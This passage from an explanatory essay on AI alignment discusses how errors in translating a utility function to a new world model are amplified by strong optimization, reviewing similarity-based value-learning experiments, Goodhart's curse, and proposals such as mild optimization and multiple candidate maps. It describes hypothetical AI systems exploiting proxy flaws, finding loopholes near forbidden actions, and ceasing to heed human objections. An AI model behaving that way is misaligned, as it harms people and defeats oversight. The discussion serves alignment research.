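γ/(1 − γ)² × mismatch,

where the mismatch is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real probabilities of what happens next and the ones the person believes in. As with an agent whose own world model is slightly wrong, the possible loss grows faster than the total reward as the agent plans further ahead. An agent that plans far ahead can therefore lose almost everything through a small misunderstanding, although the bound doesn't show that it usually will.

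The researchers made the maze experiment easier by giving the joint method the two possible construals. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features that a person might or might not notice. The main lesson for translation is that if φ or the old utility function is built from examples of people's behaviour, a conceptual misunderstanding shifts the ratings of all states involving that concept in the same direction. These errors don't cancel out when a utility function adds up many dimensions, as small independent errors do.

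### Learning values with different similarities

Rane and colleagues compared a right set of concepts with a wrong one. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) instead varied the amount of agreement and counted the harmful choices that followed.

Wynn and colleagues' agents represent actions only through a table of how similar each pair of actions is. An agent picks an action, receives a score for it, and uses the table to guess the scores of similar actions. For example, if an agent learns that stealing sweets is bad and its table resembles a person's, it will also guess that stealing money is bad. The researchers measured representational agreement by the rank correlation between the agent's table and people's similarity judgements, where 1 means that both put all the pairs in the same order.

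One of the agents predicts a new action's score as a weighted sum of the scores of familiar actions, with weights that depend on the similarities between actions. This is close to a translation map, since de Blanc's stochastic φ also rates a new state by averaging the utilities of old states.

Under simplifying assumptions, Wynn and colleagues found that the typical difference between entries in two tables is proportional to √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is their correlation. The distance between two unit vectors depends on their cosine in the same way, so here too the first small loss of agreement does disproportionate damage. They also predicted that errors in similarities between familiar and new actions would do more harm than errors in similarities among familiar actions.

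They first ran more than 2,300 simulations with 50 actions and invented morality scores. To reduce agreement, they replaced the scores of some actions with random ones before computing the table. As agreement fell, the average reward fell and the number of immoral actions rose for all three learning methods they tried. Harm increased gradually, with no level of agreement at which it suddenly began. Below a certain level of agreement, the agents did worse than a simple learner that ignores similarity and tries each action separately.

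### Real judgements

For a more realistic test, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver. They asked 200 people to judge how similar the actions were, and another 200 to rate the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, including morality, honesty and compassion. The agents' similarity tables came from 20 language and embedding models, whose agreement with people's similarity judgments ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

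Each agent first learned from 25 of the actions, choosing among ten random ones at each of 1,000 steps. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback. A choice counted as bad if people had rated the action below 50. The table shows the correlation between representational agreement and the number of bad choices, so a negative number means that agents with higher agreement tended to make fewer bad choices.

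| Value | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | +0.14 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | +0.13 | −0.56 |
| Integrity | +0.22 | −0.51 |
| Honesty | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Popularity | −0.20 | −0.58 |
| Difficulty | −0.17 | +0.22 |

On new actions, better agreement was associated with fewer bad choices for nine of the ten values. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard. During learning, the association was weak, and for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, better agreement was associated with more bad choices.

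Wynn and colleagues explain that the agents with better agreement made more choices rated just below 50 but far fewer rated near 0. If so, the number of bad actions is a misleading measure, because a slightly bad action counts as much as a terrible one. These agents did earn higher average scores on these values. Still, the finding weakens the paper's broader claim that human-like representations make learning safer, at least for anyone who cares about the number of bad actions.

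The results on new actions are more relevant to translation, because a translated utility function gets no corrective feedback. They also support the prediction about which similarities matter. For morality, agreement on the similarities between familiar and new actions correlated with bad choices at −0.77, compared with −0.49 for agreement on familiar actions alone. A translator should therefore be most accurate in relating new states to the old ones people have rated, and a good fit among the old ones is weaker evidence of safety.

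None of the 20 models had an agreement above 0.40, so most of the range was untested. Wynn and colleagues partly filled this gap by blending each model's table with people's own judgements. Every model performed better as the share of human judgements grew. Because blending changes the agreement directly, it gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing models that also differ in other ways.

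### Perfect agreement is not enough

Wynn and colleagues tested the two extremes in a control experiment. They gave one agent people's own similarity judgements, which is perfect agreement by the researchers' measure. They gave the other a table that compared actions only by the length of their descriptions. These are the numbers of bad choices each agent made in 1,000 steps on new actions.

| Value | People's similarities | Similarity by length |
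|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 430 |
| Morality | 18 | 438 |
| Honesty | 75 | 547 |
| Social status | 268 | 572 |
| Enjoyability | 398 | 578 |
| Compassion | 410 | 562 |

People's similarity judgments were better for every value, but the agent that used them still made a bad choice on compassion 41 percent of the time. The agent seems to have had good options, since it made only 57 bad choices on compassion while learning. The errors more likely arose because people's overall sense of which actions are alike doesn't track compassion closely enough for scores on 25 actions to predict scores on 25 others. A single measure of agreement averages over everything people might care about, as CKA does for neural networks, so even a perfect score doesn't mean that a particular value will carry over.

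Wynn and colleagues also tested nine chat models, including versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3, which chose actions directly from the text and a list of earlier rewards. Models that agreed more with people still tended to make fewer immoral choices, but the correlation was only −0.16. Most of the models averaged less than one immoral choice, which left little room for differences between them. Current models are much more capable and would need a harder test. Immoral choices were probably rare because training on human preferences already teaches chat models to avoid stealing or cheating, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that have to rely on a translated goal.

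### Selection and concepts together

Laidlaw and colleagues varied how far an agent could depart from ordinary behaviour, but used one fixed proxy for each task. Wynn and colleagues varied agreement over concepts, but their agents always chose from ten actions, which is mild selection compared with the search that produced the parked car. Rane and colleagues measured whether a learner inferred the right preference, but did not have an agent optimize for the inferred preference.

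Liu and colleagues come closest to varying both. They trained traffic agents under different assumed correlations between the proxy and the goal, then computed the worst case for several possible actual correlations. The assumed correlation determines how strongly the method restrains the agents. Results are in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy.

| Correlation assumed in training | Real correlation 0.1 | Real correlation 0.3 | Real correlation 0.5 | Real correlation 0.9 |
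|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2,795 | −268 | −82 | −22 |
| 0.5 | −77,100 | −19,500 | −6,168 | −1,350 |
| 0.9 | −301,000 | −95,100 | −27,300 | −9,330 |

The agent that relied least on the proxy had the best worst-case result in every column, even the last, where the true correlation was 0.9 and another agent had been trained for exactly that value. With ideal training, that other agent would have done best in the last column, so the table partly reflects how hard these agents are to train. In the tomato task, the most cautious setting was not always the best, and Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate assumption when the real correlation is unknown.

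Correlation between rewards also doesn't measure agreement over concepts. Two models can share concepts but weigh them differently, or rate every ordinary situation alike despite having different concepts. The figures in the table are calculated for the worst goal that fits a given correlation, not measured in agents whose concepts differed from a person's.

So none of these four studies measures how the concept agreement an agent needs depends on how hard it searches. Wynn and colleagues' design could be extended to measure this. Researchers could use several thousand rated actions instead of 50, let the agent choose from 10, 100 or 1,000 at a time, and repeat this at each level of agreement. They could then record how bad the chosen actions were as well as how many fell below the cutoff.

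## Arguments over whether high precision is needed

Nobody has measured how well a translated utility function holds up under strong optimization, so AI safety researchers still argue about how precise the translation must be. Some expect an optimizer to find any serious flaw that remains. Others expect translation between capable models to be nearly exact where it matters, and others think nobody should build a system that maximizes a translated utility function.

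### Goodhart's curse

The best-known argument for high precision comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, whose *Goodhart's Curse* combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one it has overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average. It will also tend to pick options whose estimates are noisy.

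In Yudkowsky's example, five actions are each worth $10, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Five other actions each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The estimates are unbiased, but if their errors are normal and independent, the agent picks a losing action about 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if it chose at random.

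For a translated utility function, this means a search favours the parts of the new model where φ is least reliable. The argument is therefore about where the errors are, which matters more as selection gets stronger.

Decision analysts' remedy is to discount high estimates according to how noisy they are. Suppose the agent knows how noisy each estimate is, and expects actions to be worth −$5 on average with a standard deviation of $15. It should then treat a noisy estimate of $150 as about −$2, but a precise estimate of $12 as still about $12. Yudkowsky replies that the remedy works only if these assumptions are right, and that a wide search will find the places where they are wrong. In the example, if the agent mistakes just one noisy estimate for a precise one, it will pick that action, which loses money, about 37 percent of the time.

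Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions for the curse. One example suggests that the best state for a proxy can be worthless for the goal, even when the goal's best state does fairly well on the proxy. An AI that maximized smiles might fill space with microscopic smiley faces and produce no happiness. An AI that maximized human happiness would still produce more smiles than usual, though perhaps only 10⁻³⁰ of the possible number.

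Later theorems supplied some of the missing conditions by comparing the tails of the goal and the error. In a discussion of *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant objects that writing a proxy as the goal plus an error suggests the goal is still present everywhere in the proxy, when a bad specification might lose it entirely in some places. Any proxy can be written as the goal plus some error, so the objection applies to the assumption that the error is unrelated to the goal, which fails when φ merges good and bad states.

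### Whether small differences are dangerous

The curse doesn't apply to a map whose error is tiny at every state, because the loss is at most twice the largest error. Yudkowsky's argument concerns maps that are badly wrong somewhere. The disagreement is therefore more about whether anyone can build a map with no large errors than about how much harm small errors do.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. One gap, according to the summary in *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, is that small differences in utility functions may not be catastrophic. AI systems may learn human values well enough, just as they learn faces without leaving out the nose.

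The analogy is weaker than it looks, because generating a typical face doesn't involve searching for an extreme. If an optimizer searches for the image a face detector rates highest, it may find a pattern that nobody would recognize as a face. Image classifiers do make such mistakes, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that they can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on unfamiliar images. Both can be true because ordinary users don't search for the images most likely to fool a classifier.

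People's brains and concepts also differ, so a commenter on Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) asks whether one person would be just as dangerous to another if they became powerful enough. If every imperfect grasp of someone else's values led to disaster, nobody could safely trust a powerful friend or relative.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* includes a reply that compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering. These two groups of moral philosophers agree about many everyday choices, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians might leave it empty. The example shows that a small average disagreement can hide a very large one at the extremes,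 but not that this is typical, since both groups would push a simple theory to the limit and most people wouldn't.

### The hope that concepts are shared

Wentworth, whose theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which one agent's concept can be recovered from another's, is more hopeful about getting an accurate map. *The Plan* (2025) explains why with the example of a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their motion. After a short time, an observer can predict the gas only from quantities that the collisions leave unchanged, such as its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. The same limit applies to a person, an alien or a superintelligence, because it depends on the gas, not the observer. If many human concepts are natural in this sense, a capable AI should have them too.

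Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes finding the AI's internal concept for the goal researchers want, finding the part of the AI that searches for plans, and rewiring the search to aim at that concept. Researchers would then need a translation only to identify the right concept, not to rate every state. If this worked, it would reduce the largest error as well as the average, since the AI would apply its own accurate concept everywhere, but it would not weaken the search.

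Wentworth thinks that researchers would probably have to write the goal in the AI's internal language instead of finding it there ready-made, and that "user intention" may be easier to express than "human values". Wentworth also doesn't assume that a rough translation is good enough, and warns that aiming a superintelligence at a target that is not quite right would mean "game over".

Wentworth and Yudkowsky agree on much of what would follow from a bad translation. In the 2024 post, Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about AI concepts being alien at about 10 to 20 percent, and says that in such a world a 99 percent chance of doom would be reasonable. The concern is that a faithful description of a human concept might be very long in the AI's language, so installing it would take very high precision. Suppose a description has 1,000 independent parts and all of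 them must be right. If each part has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the whole description has only a 37 percent chance.

### Whether human values are among the shared concepts

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that some concepts are more likely to match than others. An AI's model of the physical world might well include electrons. Concepts about possible actions should match less closely, and concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind should match least. "Easy to understand" is an example, because what a mind finds easy depends on how it works. Yudkowsky argued that human values also depend heavily on human minds. If so, translation errors would be concentrated in the concepts a utility function needs, and tests on physical concepts would not reveal them.

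In a later reply, Wentworth concedes that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way a person does. But an AI that predicts people might still need the concept "easy for a human to understand". Another commenter makes the same point about values, arguing that anything that predicts human behaviour well has to represent what people are trying to achieve, so researchers with good enough tools could find and use that representation.

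However, a model can represent people's values without pursuing them, and a good predictor may contain several concepts close to the right one. It would need to represent both what people say they value and what their choices suggest they value, and these often differ. Researchers can't tell from high predictive accuracy which concept to use as the goal.

The AI might not reason with human concepts. Wentworth gives the extreme example of an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could predict people's behaviour by simulating them, but anyone who wanted to give it a goal would have to specify the goal in terms of quantum fields. A commenter suggests that the AI could instead predict how people would answer questions such as whether something still counts as "the company". That would solve much of the translation problem in ordinary cases. But if the AI then maximizes predicted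 approval, it will look for situations that people would approve of by mistake. Even a perfect prediction of people's judgement reproduces their oversights, such as the unseen genocide in *The Pointers Problem*.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* raises the different objection that the concept may be too vague when researchers select it. Its example is an 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls to decide whether to eat meat. The altruist's real concern is probably closer to whether animals can suffer or matter morally, but "soul" doesn't settle which. Similarly, an AI learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. A search aimed at a vague concept might work well for a while, then go wrong as the AI learns finer distinctions and the concept could be extended in several ways. The post suggests repeating the aiming step throughout training, so that the AI refines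 the concept as it becomes more capable. This would require a good specification of the goal from the start.

*Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* argues that the examples beginners give of AI misunderstanding a request, such as making people happy with electrodes in their brains, arise when the AI's concepts are cruder than a person's. The post expects ordinary progress in AI to fix most of these cases. It says that translating into concepts far richer than a person's is harder, and compares this to translating between a rat's view of the world and a human's. The proposed test is to train an agent to play a game, change the rules so that the agent's concepts miss some possibilities, and transfer its goals to a new agent. Varying the new agent's intelligence would show whether a translation that works for a weak agent also works for a strong one.

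### Systems that do not maximize a fixed function

Another response is that the problem comes from the agent's design. Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* discusses agents designed to seek plans that score highly on some grading procedure. If the procedure estimates how many diamonds a very smart person would expect a plan to produce, the agent cares about the estimate and not about diamonds, so it has a reason to look for plans that the procedure overrates. Turner thinks a procedure that could withstand this search would be extremely hard to build. Turner also thinks it is unnecessary, because training could give an agent useful motivations without one.

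Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals would probably leave a world with almost nothing that people value, but argues that people don't need to build such optimizers, only AI systems that follow instructions and refuse dangerous actions, such as resisting shutdown. An agent of this kind might refuse to lie now even if that meant telling five lies later, because it judges the action itself instead of adding up the consequences. Its motivations could be quite alien, as long as it behaves safely in the situations it actually encounters.

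This changes both the selection strength and which concepts need an accurate translation. An agent that refuses to lie has to recognize lying, but it doesn't need a complete account of human values. The translation must be precise at the boundary of the forbidden category, because an agent that also pursues a long-term goal will look for plans just outside it. Carlsmith discusses this as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. If lying is forbidden, the agent may find an equally harmful plan that doesn't count as lying. The risk is greatest when many harmful plans would work, so Carlsmith also wants people to limit an AI's options.

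Developers will still want some systems to pursue results over years. A ban on illegal methods, for example, also makes it harder to earn money. Carlsmith acknowledges these tensions and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motivations to restrain AI systems smarter than people.

It may also be hard to tell how strongly a system is selecting. In the comments on Wentworth's proposal for rewiring the search, one critic points out that no computer can compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. A practical system might compare ten, or a million, and most of its skill would lie in which plans it generated. A system that compares only ten plans can still select very strongly if training has taught it to generate plans that score well, and restricting the final comparison wouldn't undo that earlier selection.

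### What restraint costs

Limiting optimization reduces performance, and the loss depends on how good the best options are. Suppose the translation is perfect, so that limiting optimization has no benefit. If the options' utilities are normally distributed, a random pick from the top 10 percent averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.95 for the top millionth. If instead a few options are far better than the rest, so that only one in x² has a utility above x, the top 10 percent average about 6 and the top millionth average 2,000. Limiting optimization therefore loses little performance on tasks with many good solutions, but a lot on tasks such as finding a rare breakthrough.

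An aspiration-based agent limits its search by aiming for a satisfactory rating instead of the highest one. If it draws options at random and takes the first one rated above a fixed threshold, it is equivalent to a quantilizer with q equal to the share of options above the threshold. It therefore has the same guarantee and depends just as much on a trustworthy source of options.

*Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argues that mild optimization weakens the bias towards overrated options but doesn't remove it. This is correct, but a reduced bias may be enough if the designer can keep q fixed and the average error is small compared with q. Defining the limit is harder. Yudkowsky considers mild optimization promising, but warns that an imperfect definition may leave a loophole. For example, a plan to build a second, unrestricted optimizer might count as a single satisfactory action.

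### Keeping several candidate maps

A system could also keep several translation maps that fit the available evidence and compare the ratings they produce. If a state rates highly under one map and poorly under another, at least one map is wrong, and the comparison reveals an error that neither map would reveal alone. The system can then avoid the state, or ask people about it and discard the maps that their answer contradicts.

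How the system combines the ratings matters, because if it maximizes their average, it is still maximizing a single fixed function, much as it would with de Blanc's stochastic φ. In his post *All I know is Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong makes the related point that if an agent thinks each possible error is exactly as likely as its mirror image, the errors cancel and the agent maximizes the proxy as if it had no doubts.

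Armstrong argues that people usually know more than this. Suppose a factory's proxy counts straight pieces of metal, while its owner wants nails. The mirror-image goal would be twice the number of straight pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody would want. If people know that maximizing the proxy would be worse than business as usual, they can rule out every candidate goal that doesn't rank it as worse. For each remaining goal, moving from business as usual to maximizing the proxy increases the error by more than it increases the rating. Averaging over only these goals no longer gives back the proxy.

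Commenters replied that this knowledge rules out one bad plan, but the agent may find another that exploits the proxy differently. The agent also can't use it to work out when to stop. One commenter considers a proxy that omits a good which competes for resources with the goods it includes. As with the content recommender, utility rises at first and then falls, and the turning point depends on how many resources are spare. The right time to stop therefore ranges from before the agent starts, if no resources are spare, to never, if resources are unlimited.

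A more cautious system can rate each state by the lowest rating that any candidate map gives it. It then overrates a state only if every map does. Suppose each of three maps badly overrates a region with probability 0.001, and the system picks the highest-rated of N random options. The table shows the chance that it picks a worthless one.

| Options drawn | One map | Three maps, independent errors | Three maps that share a tenth of their errors |
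|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.0001% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.001% | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.995% |

If the errors are independent, the maps disagree on about 30 of 10,000 options, so people could reasonably check every disagreement. Each map's average error is unchanged, but errors are now dangerous only where all the maps are wrong together. If the maps share a tenth of their errors, the system can search only ten times as many options for the same risk.

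### When all the candidates err alike

In De Blanc's corridor, this can happen when the goal is to stand on the third square. Two simple maps from the five-square corridor to the four-square one match the sensor readings and keep the squares in order without merging the two next to the walls. They differ only in whether they map the new middle square to old square 2 or old square 3.

| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
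|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating if the middle square maps to old 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rating if the middle square maps to old 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Intended, counting from the left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A cautious agent goes to square 4, where both maps give a rating of 1. If the person who set the goal was counting from the left, that is the wrong square. Asking about the disagreement doesn't fix this, because the agent asks only about square 3 and learns that it is good, but doesn't learn that square 4 is bad. A third map, which sends new square 4 to old square 4, would have revealed the error. But old square 4 is next to the wall and new square 4 isn't, so this map contradicts the sensors and de Blanc's method would reject it. Choosing maps only by how well they predict can therefore remove the one that would have revealed the error.

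The same thing can happen whenever the old model lacks a distinction that matters, because every candidate's ratings come from the same old utility function. Maps fitted to the same data can also share blind spots. Random differences between maps are less worrying because they tend to show up as disagreement.

Yudkowsky describes how agreement can also become misleading over time. Suppose designers define human values by a formula that refers to human brains. At first, the AI knows little about brains, so it treats a shout of "stop" as evidence about what the formula means. Later it scans a brain, resolves all its uncertainty about what the formula means, and concludes that the formula recommends giving everyone heroin. It no longer has any reason to listen to objections, because its designers never made it uncertain about whether the formula itself was right.

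Yudkowsky also doubts that permanent uncertainty would solve the problem. If no evidence can change the AI's candidates, people's objections can't change them either. An AI cautious enough to avoid every possible error might never act, which would tempt its programmers to add exceptions for cases that look safe. An optimizer could then exploit any mistakes in those exceptions.

Agreement between candidate maps is better evidence if they had a real chance to disagree. Designers could fit the maps to data from different sources, start from old models that divide the world differently, and keep some maps that predict slightly less well. People would also have to check some of the highest-rated states on which all the maps agree, because asking only about disagreements will never reveal an error that all the maps share.
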